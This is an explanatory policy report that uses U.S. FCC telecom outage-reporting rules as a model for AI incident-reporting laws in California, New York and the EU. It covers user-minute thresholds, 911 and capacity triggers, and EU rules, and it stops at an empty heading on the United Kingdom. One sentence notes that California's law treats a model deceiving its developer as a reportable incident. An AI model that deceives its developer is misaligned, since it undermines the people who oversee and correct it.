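# Setting reporting thresholds for AI incidents on the model of telecom outage regulation

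## What outage reporting is and why AI lawmakers face the same choices

Outage reporting is the legal duty of communications companies to tell a regulator when a large part of their network fails. An outage is a significant loss or degradation of users' ability to connect and communicate, caused by a failure in a provider's network. In the United States the regulator is the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which has required such reports from telephone companies since 1992. Its rules specify which failures a company must report, how quickly it must file, what it must explain and who may read the report.

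Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have recently passed laws that require AI developers to report certain incidents to government. They had to settle the same questions as telecom regulators, with a much shorter record of past failures to draw on.

### The failures of 1991 and the first rule

On 26 June 1991, about 5 million Bell Atlantic customers in Washington, D.C., Maryland, Virginia and West Virginia lost telephone service for eight hours, and 3 million Pacific Bell customers around Los Angeles lost it for three. Pittsburgh and San Francisco had outages on 1 July. All these places relied on Signaling System 7, a computer network that, according to Time's *Communications Disconnected Part 2*, chooses the most efficient route for each call. The manufacturer, DSC Communications of Texas, blamed its own software. Deseret News' *Typo disrupted phone service to 12 million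 last summer* (1991) reported that by November the company had traced the trouble to one programmer's mistake.

The FCC's investigators were equally troubled that the companies had not shared information with one another. Key operations staff at Bell Atlantic did not know that Pacific Bell had suffered a failure on 10 June. The investigators concluded that the local companies could have avoided the later outages, or at least limited them, if they had shared such information. They also found virtually no sign that the telephone system as a whole was becoming less reliable, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Outages Linked to Phone Firms' Failure to Share Information*.

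In 1991, a failure at the long-distance carrier AT&T in New York City cancelled or delayed 1,174 flights, and there was a general sense that outages were becoming more common. *Interruptions of Telephone Service* (1993), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that nobody, including the FCC, knew how often major outages occurred. To find out, GAO asked the 15 holding companies that ran most local lines and the three biggest long-distance carriers to list every outage in 1990 and 1991 that affected at least 10,000 customers for 15 minutes or more. They reported 1,006 outages affecting 69 million customers. Software problems accounted for only a fifth of the outages but more than half of the affected customers.

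The FCC had already proposed a reporting rule in September 1991, in *Amendment of Part 63 of the Commission's Rules Regarding Notification* (1991), and adopted it the following February. The rule took effect on 6 April 1992, according to the industry's Outage Reporting and Customer Notification Team (1996). It required wireline telephone companies to report any outage that potentially affected at least 50,000 customers and lasted at least 30 minutes. They had 90 minutes to alert the FCC, where a duty officer took notices around the clock, and 30 days to send a full written account. Cellular and satellite carriers were exempt.

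Starting in June 1992, the Network Reliability Council, an advisory body of industry leaders and users, tried a threshold of 30,000 customers instead of 50,000, and then recommended it. GAO calculated that in 1990 and 1991 the higher threshold would have captured 121 outages affecting 47.6 million customers. The lower one would have added 161 outages affecting 6.1 million customers, more than doubling the number of reports for a modest gain in customers covered. The FCC made the lower threshold permanent in 1994, as it announced in *Telephone Service Outage Reporting Requirements Strengthened* (1994), and added outages at airports, 911 emergency facilities and similar sites regardless of the number of customers affected.

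### Mobile, cable, satellite and internet telephony

By the end of 2003 the United States had 158.8 million wireless subscribers and 181.4 million wireline users, but the rule still covered only wireline carriers. The attacks of 11 September 2001 had shown how much rescue workers depended on mobile phones and pagers. Between 1999 and 2003 the FCC first tried repeatedly to persuade the industry to run a voluntary reporting trial for companies outside the rule. Fewer than three dozen companies enrolled, and most of their reports were missing critical information.

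In August 2004, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) extended compulsory outage reporting to wireless, cable and satellite providers in *New Part 4 of the Commission's Rules Concerning Disruptions to Communications* (2004). These Part 4 rules replaced those of 1992. They introduced a common measure of outage size for all kinds of network, and electronic filing through what is now the Network Outage Reporting System (NORS). They also ended public access to the reports, because the FCC feared that the details would help terrorists.

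The FCC next extended the rules to internet telephony providers in *Extension of the Commission's Rules Regarding Outage Reporting* (2012), effective 16 December that year. Internet telephony supplied 31 percent of residential telephone subscriptions at the end of 2010, and a series of failures had raised doubts about whether its customers could reach 911. The FCC had also proposed covering broadband internet service, as well as cases in which a connection existed but worked too badly for people to communicate. Industry objected strongly, partly because of the cost, and the FCC postponed both, so internet telephony companies had to report only a complete loss of service. This decision is instructive for AI because AI systems are very often still running when they do harm.

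The basic duty to report outages has changed little since then. The FCC's *Resilient Networks* (2026) simplified a separate reporting system for disasters. Providers that report through that system are excused from NORS reporting only while a disaster activation lasts.

### One outage from start to finish

Suppose a switch fails at 2:00 p.m. and cuts off 30,000 telephone users. By 2:30 the failure has reached the FCC's general threshold of 900,000 user-minutes (the outage's length in minutes multiplied by the number of users it potentially affects). The company's engineers establish this at 2:45, so the company must file a notification in NORS by 4:45. The notification gives only basic facts, such as when and where the failure happened, why it is reportable, roughly how many customers it affects and whether it touched 911 service. Within three calendar days, the company must file an initial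 report with whatever it then knows. If it finds on further investigation that the outage fell short of the threshold, it withdraws its filings (Congressional Research Service, *Cellular Network Outage Reporting and Restoration During Disasters*, 2025). Otherwise, it must file a final report within 30 days of discovering the outage. The company must attest to this report and disclose in it, among other things, whether a lack of backup equipment or routes contributed. A specialist division of the FCC then analyses the filings for trends.

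### What counts as an AI incident

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or, on wider definitions, could have done so. If hospital software misreads a chart and the resulting wrong dose harms a patient, that is a harm event. If a nurse notices the wrong dose in time, it is a near miss, an event that could have caused reportable harm but did not.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares existing definitions of an AI incident and shows that they differ mainly on whether to include near misses. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries whose definitions other bodies often borrow, counts only events that led to harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure or a violation of human rights. The EU's AI Act mostly does the same. The AI Incident Database,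 a public collection of cases, also includes "near harm", and a similar collection, the AIAAIC Repository, includes events that could cause harm. Most of what California's law covers requires injury or damage, but one clause covers a model that deceives its developer, even if no one has been hurt.

Some of this disagreement exists because the term is new; the OECD still described it as "emerging" in 2024. More of it probably exists because the definitions serve different purposes. An overly broad definition adds some irrelevant entries to a public database, but in a law it exposes companies to penalties for failing to report events they never thought of as incidents, so legislators have good reason to define the term narrowly.

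A harder problem remains, and better drafting may not solve it. Sidhu and colleagues list these questions as unsolved: when a single AI incident begins and ends, whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm that one model spreads across many people or deployments. Telephone engineers seldom face such questions, because an outage starts when calls stop going through and ends when they go through again. Diffuse harm, which is spread thinly over many people and visible only in aggregate, has no such clear start or end. The definitions treat it very differently, perhaps unintentionally. AIAAIC's refers to a "sudden" event that becomes public, which seems to exclude slow and unnoticed harm altogether, whereas the OECD's allows for a "series of events" and leaves more room for diffuse harm.

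### Three AI laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Since January 2026, these developers have had to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

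New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also binds frontier developers. Amendments in March 2026 brought it close to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A new office inside the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and must also accept them from members of the public, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

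Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or built into medical devices, to report serious incidents to national authorities. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes a change under which providers report to the European Commission's AI Office instead if they built the system on their own general-purpose model. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that an amending regulation of July 2026 postponed the main high-risk rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety laws. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* identifies the postponed rules as sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 73 is not among them, but the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are, so Article 73 will cover few systems until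 those rules apply. Separate obligations for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. A voluntary code of practice sets them out in detail, and developers of the most capable models who sign it undertake to report serious incidents to the AI Office.

### The parts of a reporting regime

The FCC's rules and the AI laws both have six parts: the trigger that makes an event reportable, the deadline, the duty to report, confidentiality, the explanation of causes, and the use of the data. California's law is the easiest of the AI laws to compare with the FCC's rules.

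| Working part | FCC's Part 4 rules | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | For most networks, 30 minutes and 900,000 user-minutes, plus special cases | A critical safety incident, defined mainly by death, injury or very large damage |
| Deadline | 120 minutes, then 3 days, then 30 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| Duty to report | Compulsory for wireline, wireless, cable, satellite and internet telephony providers | Compulsory for frontier developers; the public may also report |
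| Confidentiality | Confidential by default, with access for some public agencies | Exempt from the state's public records law |
| Explanation of causes | Detailed final report | A "short and plain statement" of the incident |
| Use of the data | FCC staff look for trends and take them up with companies | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |

AI incident reporting most closely resembles telecom outage reporting in its legal provisions, such as mandatory reporting and confidentiality. The two are least alike in what triggers a report and how causes are explained, because both depend on engineering knowledge of how the system fails.

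Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended a system for reporting harm from AI after release in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor had requested. They argued that even perfectly designed safety policies will not prevent every bad outcome. They called thresholds "imperfect but necessary tools" and advised lawmakers to decide what a policy is meant to achieve before setting a threshold, and to include a way to change the threshold, or what it measures, later.

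Telecom is a tempting model for AI lawmakers because its regulator has had so much evidence to learn from. Outages are frequent and resemble one another. Six kinds of cause, including cut cables and faulty hardware, accounted for 873 of the 1,006 outages that GAO counted. The industry could therefore work out what tends to go wrong, and by 2004 it had written more than 700 recommended practices for preventing failures and recovering from them. The FCC also employs people who understand networks and can compare filings from competing companies, which no single company can do. It has worked on outage reporting for 34 years, long enough to have changed its thresholds, widened its coverage, and tried and abandoned voluntary reporting.

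The AI laws start without most of these advantages. California has assigned incident reporting to an emergency management agency and New York to a financial regulator, and neither has earlier reports to compare new ones with. The FCC had none in 1991 either, but GAO could fill the gap with a questionnaire because every telephone company it asked already knew what an outage was.

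## How telecom rules measure the size of an outage

Besides defining an outage, telecom rules must set how large one has to be before a company reports it. In 2004, the FCC reviewed its threshold of 30,000 customers and 30 minutes. It judged that the two conditions had generally worked well, but found that companies did not have to report some very large outages and a great many long ones.

### Two faults in the old threshold

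The old rule defined a customer as someone who buys service from a carrier, and companies tended to apply the definition literally. A business with tens of thousands of telephone lines therefore counted as one customer. In its February 2004 proposal, the FCC gave the examples of General Motors and the US government, whose hundreds of thousands of telephone users could all lose service without any company having to file a report. The FCC had never intended this, and had explained in its 1992 order that "customers" meant potential users and that a carrier should report an outage at one large client if enough people there were likely to lose service. But the definition in the rule itself still allowed the literal reading.

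The other fault was the fixed minimum of 30,000 customers. An outage affecting 29,999 customers would not meet the general threshold even if, as the FCC wrote in its final order that August, it lasted "forever". This mattered in practice because most telephone switches are small. According to the FCC, the country had 30,191 switches with telephone numbers assigned to them at the end of 2003, and only 14.9 percent of these had 30,000 numbers or more. Any of the others could fail completely, for any length of time, without reaching the general threshold. The FCC worried that long outages might be happening routinely in the places these switches served and that it had no way of finding out.

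### The 2004 formula

The FCC replaced customers with users and made the required number of users depend on how long the outage lasts. A company must report an outage if it meets both of these conditions:

- duration ≥ 30 minutes
- duration in minutes × users potentially affected ≥ 900,000

The second quantity is the outage's size in user-minutes. *Disruptions to Communications* (2004), the FCC's official summary of the rule, explains that the figure of 900,000 comes from multiplying the two parts of the old threshold, 30 minutes and 30,000 users. The FCC started from a rule that had applied to the industry for ten years and let a longer duration make up for fewer users. It did not derive the figure from any estimate of the harm caused by losing a minute of telephone service.

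| Users potentially affected | Duration | User-minutes | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 30 minutes | 900,000 | Yes |
| 29,999 | 30 minutes | 899,970 | No, but yes a minute later |
| 2,500 | 6 hours | 900,000 | Yes |
| 1,000 | 6 hours | 360,000 | No, until it has lasted 15 hours |
| 625 | 24 hours | 900,000 | Yes |
| 1,000,000 | 29 minutes | 29,000,000 | No, because it is under 30 minutes |

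Outages shorter than 30 minutes are not reportable, however many users they affect. A 30-minute outage is reportable if it affects at least 30,000 users, and this threshold halves each time the duration doubles: 15,000 at one hour, 7,500 at two and 3,750 at four. In principle, an outage affecting a single user becomes reportable after 625 days. The old rule kept the threshold at 30,000 users for longer outages, so the new rule covers everything the old one did and adds long outages that affect fewer users.

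The outage in the last row of the table is 32 times the size of the threshold, but it does not have to be reported because it lasted one minute less than the half-hour minimum. The FCC kept this minimum from its 1992 rule, and it also applies to the other triggers in the general reporting rule, including those that do not depend on the number of users.

### Why the rule counts people who might have called

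A user is "potentially affected" if an attempt to make or receive a call would have failed, whether or not the person tried. The FCC reasoned that people expect telephones to work at all times and often need them unexpectedly, especially in emergencies. It added that an outage may prevent a company from knowing who tried to call.

The Alliance for Telecommunications Industry Solutions (ATIS), an industry standards body, and several carriers wanted to count blocked calls instead, meaning attempted calls that the network could not connect. Under their plan, a company would report an outage of at least 30 minutes if it blocked 90,000 calls by live count, or an estimated 30,000 based on records of past traffic. The FCC replied that this would measure the wrong thing. It wanted reports so that it could find weak points in the network, not rank outages by how many people they had inconvenienced.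 A switch that fails at three in the morning blocks few calls, but the same weakness could cut off a city at noon, and earthquakes and terrorist attacks can happen at any hour.

Given that purpose, the FCC was right to switch from blocked calls to potential users when deciding whether most outages were reportable, because potential users are the better measure of how badly a network could fail. Companies still had to include the number of blocked calls in their reports, and that number is the better measure of harm done.

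The FCC measures outages of tandem switches by blocked calls, because these switches connect other switches to one another and have no telephone numbers of their own to count. The threshold is 90,000 blocked calls by live count or 30,000 calls based on past traffic. The live figure is three times as high because the FCC assumes that someone who cannot get through will try about three times. Sprint, a long-distance and mobile carrier, wanted to count only the calls blocked in the first half hour. The FCC refused, because the cable breaks behind most such reports can last for hours or days. Thirty days after the outage of 11 September 2001 in New York began, AT&T's final report listed the number of blocked calls as "ongoing".

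For an outage involving a tandem switch, a company without a live count must use traffic from the same weekday and time of day within the previous 90 days. If it has no such records, it must measure comparable traffic after the outage, before its final report is due. The current rule, set out in *Outage reporting requirements* in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the company to report the outage even if it cannot obtain a figure by any of these methods.

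### How companies count users

Several companies told the FCC that nobody could count users. General Communication, Inc., a telephone company, said it was unclear how a carrier would find out how many people used the telephones at a particular business or government office, and it proposed a standard estimate of users per customer. The United States Telecom Association (USTA), which represented local telephone companies, said much the same about counting users in a large General Motors building. Others called the word "user" ambiguous.

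For each kind of network, the FCC chose a unit that companies could count from their own records. For wireline networks, the unit is the telephone number. The FCC had proposed counting every assigned number, but it accepted that this would slightly overstate the total because some customers are still waiting for their service to start. It therefore let companies count only working numbers if they knew them. ATIS objected that the data companies file on assigned numbers could be six months out of date. The FCC answered that carriers track their numbers continuously because they could not otherwise deliver a call to the right line.

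Many companies would have preferred to count lines rather than telephone numbers, but the two counts can differ widely. When a Verizon switch serving about 190,000 working telephone numbers failed, Verizon did not report the outage because it counted fewer than 28,000 "access lines" as potentially affected. That count left out the connections serving private office switchboards, where many people with their own numbers share a few outside lines. The FCC admitted that counting telephone numbers can also give too low a figure, because some office extensions have no number of their own.

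For pagers, the FCC counts everyone assigned to a failed switch. It doesn't count the failure of a single transmitter, because several transmitters broadcast each message and another may well deliver it.

Outages on mobile networks were the hardest to measure because users move about. The FCC first proposed estimating the number of users by multiplying the number of calls a switch could carry at once by ten, assuming that about ten users share each available channel. A switch built for 3,000 simultaneous calls would count as 30,000 users. Sprint objected that a mobile switch's capacity varies with the number of cell sites and even with the handsets people are using. Cingular pointed out that many people turn their phones off in restaurants and meetings. CTIA, the wireless trade association, said that the method would greatly overestimate the effect of an outage and that past traffic would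 be a better guide.

The FCC kept the method but reduced the multiplier to eight, to allow for people's movements. The same switch then counted as 24,000 users, and its failure became reportable on user-minutes alone after 37.5 minutes. The FCC rejected past traffic as a measure because many people carry a mobile phone mainly for emergencies and seldom call. It also noted that several mobile networks had become overloaded after the attacks of 11 September, when demand was unlike an ordinary day's.

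That method is no longer used. NPSTC's *FCC to Consider Modifications to Outage Reporting* describes the FCC's 2015 proposal for a more standardised way of counting mobile users that would not depend on the technology. Under the current rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, a mobile company divides its total users by its total number of full-sized cell sites and multiplies the result by the number of sites the outage disabled. A company with 10 million users and 20,000 sites has an average of 500 users per site, so the loss of 60 sites counts as 30,000 users. Anyone can check the calculation, and companies' figures are comparable. But the result is wrong for nearly every real outage, because 60 sites in the mountains count for as much as 60 in the middle of a city.

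### Objections to the threshold

The staff of the Kansas Corporation Commission, a state utility regulator, supported the formula but wanted a threshold of 150,000 user-minutes to catch rural outages. In a town with 1,000 telephone numbers, a complete failure would become reportable after two and a half hours at that threshold, compared with 15 hours at 900,000 user-minutes. The Department of Homeland Security similarly worried about missing outages on any kind of network that still had few users.

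The FCC replied that it did not need a lower number to capture rural outages, because long ones would now reach the threshold. It also described telephone service as particularly vital in rural areas, where help is farther away. This supports Kansas's number better than the FCC's own, under which that town could lose telephone service for 14 hours without appearing in the data. The FCC later seems to have noticed a similar gap in mobile service. Its *Amendments to the Commission's Rules Concerning Disruptions to Communications* (2015) suggested that companies report rural mobile outages according to the area affected, at an estimated cost to the industry of $294,560 a year. Section 4.9, which contains the general threshold, has no area-based trigger today.

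AT&T objected that the new formula would bring no material benefit to justify its cost, and it wanted to keep the minimum of 30,000 users. USTA complained that large city carriers would have to report an outage of average length that affected only 4,000 lines. (Under the formula, an outage affecting 4,000 users reaches the threshold after three hours and 45 minutes.) The FCC expected the revised rule to produce only "a few more" reports than the roughly 200 a year it had been receiving.

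Later totals give little idea of how many reports the formula itself added. By 2015 the FCC was estimating 15,783 responses a year from 1,100 companies, far more than forecast, but the rules by then covered mobile, satellite and internet telephony, and a separate trigger for failed transmission lines was bringing in a growing share of reports about minor disruptions. The evidence on cost is more useful. The FCC estimated that filing all three reports on one outage took two hours of staff time, or $160, and that the whole industry spent 30,548 hours a year on reporting, which comes to about $2.4 million at the same hourly rate. Even if the true cost were several times higher, it would be small for an industry of this size. However, the estimate covers only filling in, reviewing and submitting the forms, so a company that has to build a new system for counting its users would pay more.

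ATIS and several large carriers offered a simpler compromise, in which they would report outages affecting 30,000 or more users after 30 minutes and smaller ones after six hours. SBC, a large local telephone company, agreed that long outages below 30,000 users deserved a report but found the FCC's formula too complicated. The two-step rule needs no multiplication, which helps engineers in the middle of a failure. But under this rule, an outage affecting 20,000 people for five hours, or 6 million user-minutes, would not be reportable, while one affecting a hundred people for six hours could be.

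The same carriers wanted to limit reports to failures of equipment with built-in backup, such as a switch, and USTA wanted to exempt the simpler cables that run to customers. The FCC firmly rejected this because people who cannot make a call are in the same position whichever component fails.

### The threshold today

The Code of Federal Regulations still sets a general threshold of 900,000 user-minutes for outages in cable, mobile, wireline and internet telephony, and for the loss of satellite links that carry telephone or paging service. The FCC last amended the section in January 2024. Internet telephony outages still count only if users lose service completely. For mobile networks, the threshold covers telephone calls and "associated data" of the second generation or older, which excludes the mobile internet that most people now use.

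The FCC had a chance to revisit the 900,000 figure in 2025, when it invited companies to name any rules they wanted repealed. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Voice Providers, Public Safety at Odds on Loosening Outage Reporting* (2025), trade associations asked for more time to warn 911 centres and to file final reports after disasters. New York's utility regulator and an association of emergency communications officials opposed them. None of the requests described in the article concerned the 900,000 figure.

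Later that year the FCC (2025) proposed to excuse companies from ordinary outage reports if they were already reporting through DIRS Lite, an informal system for less severe disasters. In its May 2026 order, the FCC decided to keep requiring ordinary reports in those cases. Both documents deal with disaster reporting and leave the size threshold unchanged.

### What has to be true for user-minutes to work

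The formula counts each person as either affected or unaffected, regardless of how bad the service is. But the FCC's definition of an outage includes a "significant degradation" of the ability to communicate. In 2004 ATIS, AT&T, Verizon and others asked the FCC to narrow the definition to a total loss. The FCC refused because the major failures of 1991 were outages even though people still had a dial tone and could make local calls.

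The formula can cover a partial failure if engineers can say what share of capacity was lost. The FCC's 2004 proposal for mobile switches gave the example of a switch for 3,000 calls that runs at half capacity for an hour. It loses room for 1,500 calls, which at ten users per call makes 15,000 users and exactly 900,000 user-minutes. Partial failures of 911 service were harder to measure. By 2015 some companies were apparently reporting a 911 failure only if a call centre could receive no calls, even though hundreds or thousands of calls might be failing. The FCC asked whether companies should multiply user-minutes by the share of capacity lost, or whether an outage should begin when 80 percent of the lines to a centre were down. It also raised the problem of mobile networks that become overloaded in a disaster. Callers cannot get through, but no equipment has broken, so there may be no "failure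 or degradation" to report. The FCC guessed that a rule on overloading would lead to 420 reports a year.

Broadband raises the same difficulty. The FCC's *Disruptions to Communications* (2016) returned to the broadband reporting that the agency had postponed in 2012 and proposed basing reports on how far a network's performance had declined. Section 4.9 still contains no such threshold.

Calculating user-minutes also requires a list of users that exists before the outage. Telephone companies already keep one to connect calls and send bills, so calculating user-minutes takes them little extra work. For services with a less exact list, such as mobile phones, the FCC has had to use an average instead.

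Calculating user-minutes also requires knowing when an outage starts and ends. This is usually clear for a cut cable, but less so for a fault that comes and goes. If 100,000 people lose service for 20 minutes a day for 30 days, they lose 60 million user-minutes in total. But if each failure counts as a separate outage, none lasts long enough to be reportable.

Finally, every user-minute has to count equally. The formula gives the same weight to 30,000 people losing service for half an hour at lunchtime as to 2,500 losing it for six hours overnight. It also treats someone who never noticed the outage the same as someone who could not call an ambulance. The FCC addresses this with separate triggers for places such as airports and 911 centres, where who loses service can matter more than how many people do.

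## Triggers that do not depend on the number of users, and other countries' rules

User-minutes are a poor measure of some serious failures. A fault can stop a county's 911 calls while every other call goes through, and a broken cable may have been carrying bank transfers and air traffic data but few telephone calls. The Part 4 rules therefore have additional triggers for critical services and important equipment. Most of these triggers keep the 30-minute minimum.

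### Emergency calls

A company must report an outage that potentially affects a "911 special facility", which usually means a centre that answers emergency calls. The definitions published by FindLaw, a legal information site, describe four ways this can happen:

- Calls cannot reach a centre, and the company cannot reroute them all.
- A telephone switch loses its connection to 911.
- A centre stops receiving callers' numbers or locations.
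- The special routers that direct 911 calls can no longer process them.

The first three count only if they potentially affect at least 900,000 user-minutes, so the 911 trigger depends on size more than it appears to. It extends the count to people who lose only this function and whose telephones otherwise work. The FCC included the loss of location data in 2004 because that loss had made the difference between life and death even when the caller got through.

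In January 2011, a snow and ice storm around Washington, D.C. exposed a gap in these rules. About 10,000 mobile 911 calls failed to reach call centres in two Maryland counties, and the carrier told neither the centres nor the FCC. The calls failed at the handover from router to call centre. Before a router passes a call over a free line, the centre's equipment has to signal that it is ready. If the equipment is slow to register that the last caller has hung up, the signal fails and the router tries another line. After a second failure on the same line, the router stops using it. When many people are calling, a centre can lose one line after another this way.

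The carrier had decided it did not need to report these failures. In 2016 the FCC decided that a partial failure counts as cutting off a centre when at least 80 percent of the centre's lines can no longer deliver 911 calls properly, unless the remaining lines can carry every call along with the caller's number and location. Sprint objected that mobile carriers cannot see what is happening inside a call centre. The FCC answered that the rule applies to the companies that run the 911 lines, which commonly have alarms on them already. The 80 percent figure is easy to monitor, but it leaves out a centre that has lost 70 percent of its lines and cannot take all its calls.

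In 2023 the FCC added similar protection for the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline. Companies must warn the affected 911 or 988 facility as well as the FCC. ATIS, the industry standards body, asked that companies be excused from these warnings during disasters, when they report through a separate system. The FCC's *Modernization of the Disaster Information Reporting System (DIRS)* (2025), a draft order, rejected the request so that officials could tell the public about other ways to reach help.

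### Airports and government sites

The FCC has had more trouble with its list of important places. In 2004 it proposed to cover every airport, but the United States had more than 19,000, most of them landing areas closed to the public. The FCC settled on 806 that had scheduled flights or took traffic from congested airports. However, it dropped an earlier definition of which failures at an airport mattered, and the reports it then received were mostly about outages in airports' retail areas.

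In 2016 the FCC narrowed the list to primary airports, the busier commercial ones, and brought back the earlier definition. An outage now counts if, for example, it disrupts at least half of an airport's air traffic control links, disables its radar, or disables both a main system and its backup. It also counts if it affects an airport and the company's reporting staff know of any media attention.

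The 2004 rules relied on military bases and key government offices to identify themselves. These sites were supposed to report serious outages to the National Communications System, a federal body that could choose whether to tell the FCC. The FCC later found that neither this body nor its member agencies appeared to have followed the procedure, and the body ceased to exist in 2012.

The FCC then turned to an existing government list, the Telecommunications Service Priority programme, which ranks organisations' circuits by how urgently companies must restore them. The FCC first proposed to include every organisation enrolled in the programme or eligible for it, but companies protested that they would have to identify tens of thousands of eligible parties. The FCC settled on the top two of the programme's five levels, which cover critical national security and military communications.

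Until 2004, the FCC required carriers to report any fire that affected at least 1,000 lines for 30 minutes. It then dropped this special trigger, which had produced only a few reports, mostly of very minor outages. Major fires generally reached the main threshold anyway.

### Equipment that counts whatever it carries

The FCC added a trigger based on capacity in 2004, citing figures from the attack on the World Trade Center. The attack put about 300,000 of Verizon's telephone lines out of service, along with data circuits equivalent to another 3.6 million lines. A count of telephone users would have missed more than nine-tenths of the lost capacity.

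The unit was the DS3, a standard high-capacity circuit with 672 channels, each able to carry one call. A company had to report a failure of at least 30 minutes if the number of failed circuits multiplied by the minutes came to 1,350 or more. A failure of 45 circuits reached this threshold in 30 minutes, and a failure of one circuit reached it in 22.5 hours. Forty-five DS3s can carry 30,240 calls at once, so this threshold is close to the general one of 30,000 users for 30 minutes.

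The FCC compared a DS3 circuit to a highway and counted every working one, even if it carried little traffic. Some companies wanted to count a circuit only if more than a tenth of its channels were in use, and SBC wanted a minimum of 400 channels. The FCC replied that carriers often pass a DS3 along without separating its channels, so they could hardly know how many were in use. Counting capacity means engineers don't need to work out who was affected, but it also produces reports about failures that hardly anyone noticed.

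The trigger also covered circuits that still worked but had lost their backup. Many DS3s switch to a second path within seconds if the first one fails, and customers notice nothing. The FCC counted such a circuit as failed until the company had restored both paths. In one case, the second path failed five months after the first and all service was lost. Reports of these near misses give the regulator a chance to act before anyone loses service.

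By 2016 companies had to report the loss of a backup only if it lasted at least five days. The FCC was receiving more of these reports, took the increase as a sign that repairs were too slow, and proposed lowering the threshold to 48 hours. Companies objected that bad weather and difficult repairs could make it impossible to restore a backup that quickly, and the FCC settled on four days.

Several other kinds of equipment have their own triggers:

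- **Satellites.** An operator must report the loss of a satellite, or of a major part such as a transponder, which relays signals. Operators had argued that they could often switch to a spare. The FCC replied that satellites take a long time to replace and that using a spare leaves the network with less in reserve. It also accepted that many operators cannot tell how many people are using a transponder.
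- **Mobile switching centres.** These route calls for many cell sites, and a company must report the failure of any one of them, regardless of the number of users.
- **Signalling networks.** One supplier of Signaling System 7, the system behind the 1991 failures, may serve several small telephone companies, none of which would reach a threshold alone. The supplier must therefore report an outage that blocks 90,000 calls in total. If it cannot estimate blocked calls, it counts 500,000 lost signalling messages instead, because each attempted call generates five or six. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, companies must also report when the paired switches linking their signalling networks lose contact, however many calls this blocks.

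### How the DS3 threshold went out of date

By 2016 carriers had moved most of their heavy traffic from DS3 circuits to larger fibre links. The FCC found that the DS3 trigger was producing many more reports of minor disruptions that were unlikely to endanger anyone. The threshold was the same as in 2004, but networks had grown so much that losing 45 DS3s no longer meant a major failure.

The FCC replaced the DS3 with the OC3, a fibre circuit with the capacity of three DS3s, and set the threshold at 667 OC3 minutes. A company reaches it if 23 circuits fail for half an hour, or one fails for just over 11 hours. The change raised the threshold by almost half, although the FCC presented the new figure as equivalent to 900,000 user-minutes. At 672 channels per DS3, the old threshold was about 907,000 channel-minutes and the new one is about 1.34 million. This increase probably accounts for some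 of the fall in minor reports that the FCC expected.

CenturyLink wanted to replace the DS3 with a much larger circuit as the unit, while AT&T preferred to abolish the trigger and report only events that affected customers. The FCC chose the OC3 because small and medium-sized businesses often depend on circuits of that size, and with a larger unit it would have seen little beyond the core of the network.

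Comcast proposed measuring bandwidth directly and requiring a report whenever one gigabit per second was lost for at least 30 minutes. This measure would have held up better as equipment changed, although the number would still have needed updating as traffic grew. The FCC saw merit in the idea but wanted to study it further. The OC3 is still in the rule ten years later, even though many home broadband connections exceed its capacity of about 155 megabits per second. California's threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations for frontier developers could become outdated in the same way if developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing.

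### The European Union

The FCC applies the same user-minutes threshold everywhere. In the European Union, each country decides which outages its telecom companies must report, and some countries use no numerical thresholds. A second set of thresholds determines which of these outages the national authority passes on to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. *Technical Guideline on Incident Reporting under the EECC* (Dekker and Vytogianni, 2021) sets these EU-level thresholds by the share of a country's users affected. An outage lasting over an hour qualifies if it affects more than 15 percent of users, and the required share falls in steps to more than 1 percent for outages lasting over eight hours.

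An outage also qualifies if it lasts at least an hour, affects at least 25,000 connections and reaches 1 million user-hours (60 million user-minutes). The two tests suit countries of different sizes. In a country with 500,000 users, even a complete failure would take two hours to reach 1 million user-hours, but it would meet the percentage test after one hour. In a country with 80 million users, 15 percent is 12 million people, so a large outage would usually reach the user-hours threshold first.

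The absolute figure is 67 times the FCC's threshold, largely because it serves a different purpose. ENISA uses these reports for Europe-wide statistics and lessons, while the FCC wants to hear about individual failures as they happen. Dekker and Vytogianni also warn that a small incident can be very significant, and add conditions that apply to incidents of any size. These include loss of access to Europe's 112 emergency number, an outage on an island or an election day, and coverage on the evening news.

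The EU scheme also covers breaches in which nobody loses service. For example, the authority must include a theft of call records if it affects more than 1 percent of the service's users, however long the incident lasts. The FCC's outage triggers would not cover such a theft, because the network keeps working.

In October 2024 a broader cybersecurity directive, NIS2, replaced the telecom reporting article on which this guideline was based. The earlier law defined an incident as an event with an "actual adverse effect". ENISA's *Incident Reporting* explains that NIS2 also covers events that could severely disrupt a service. National authorities now report every quarter instead of every year, and ENISA's *Incident Reporting with CIRAS v2 Manual* shows that the reporting form has a separate category for near misses.

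Countries can still set many of the details. ECSO's *NIS2 Implementation Workshop Incident Reporting Voice of Industry* (2024), which presents companies' views, calls for standard guidelines to keep national rules from diverging. It also argues that thresholds should not depend on facts about a provider's business customers, such as how many users they have, because the provider often cannot access this information.

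### The United Kingdom

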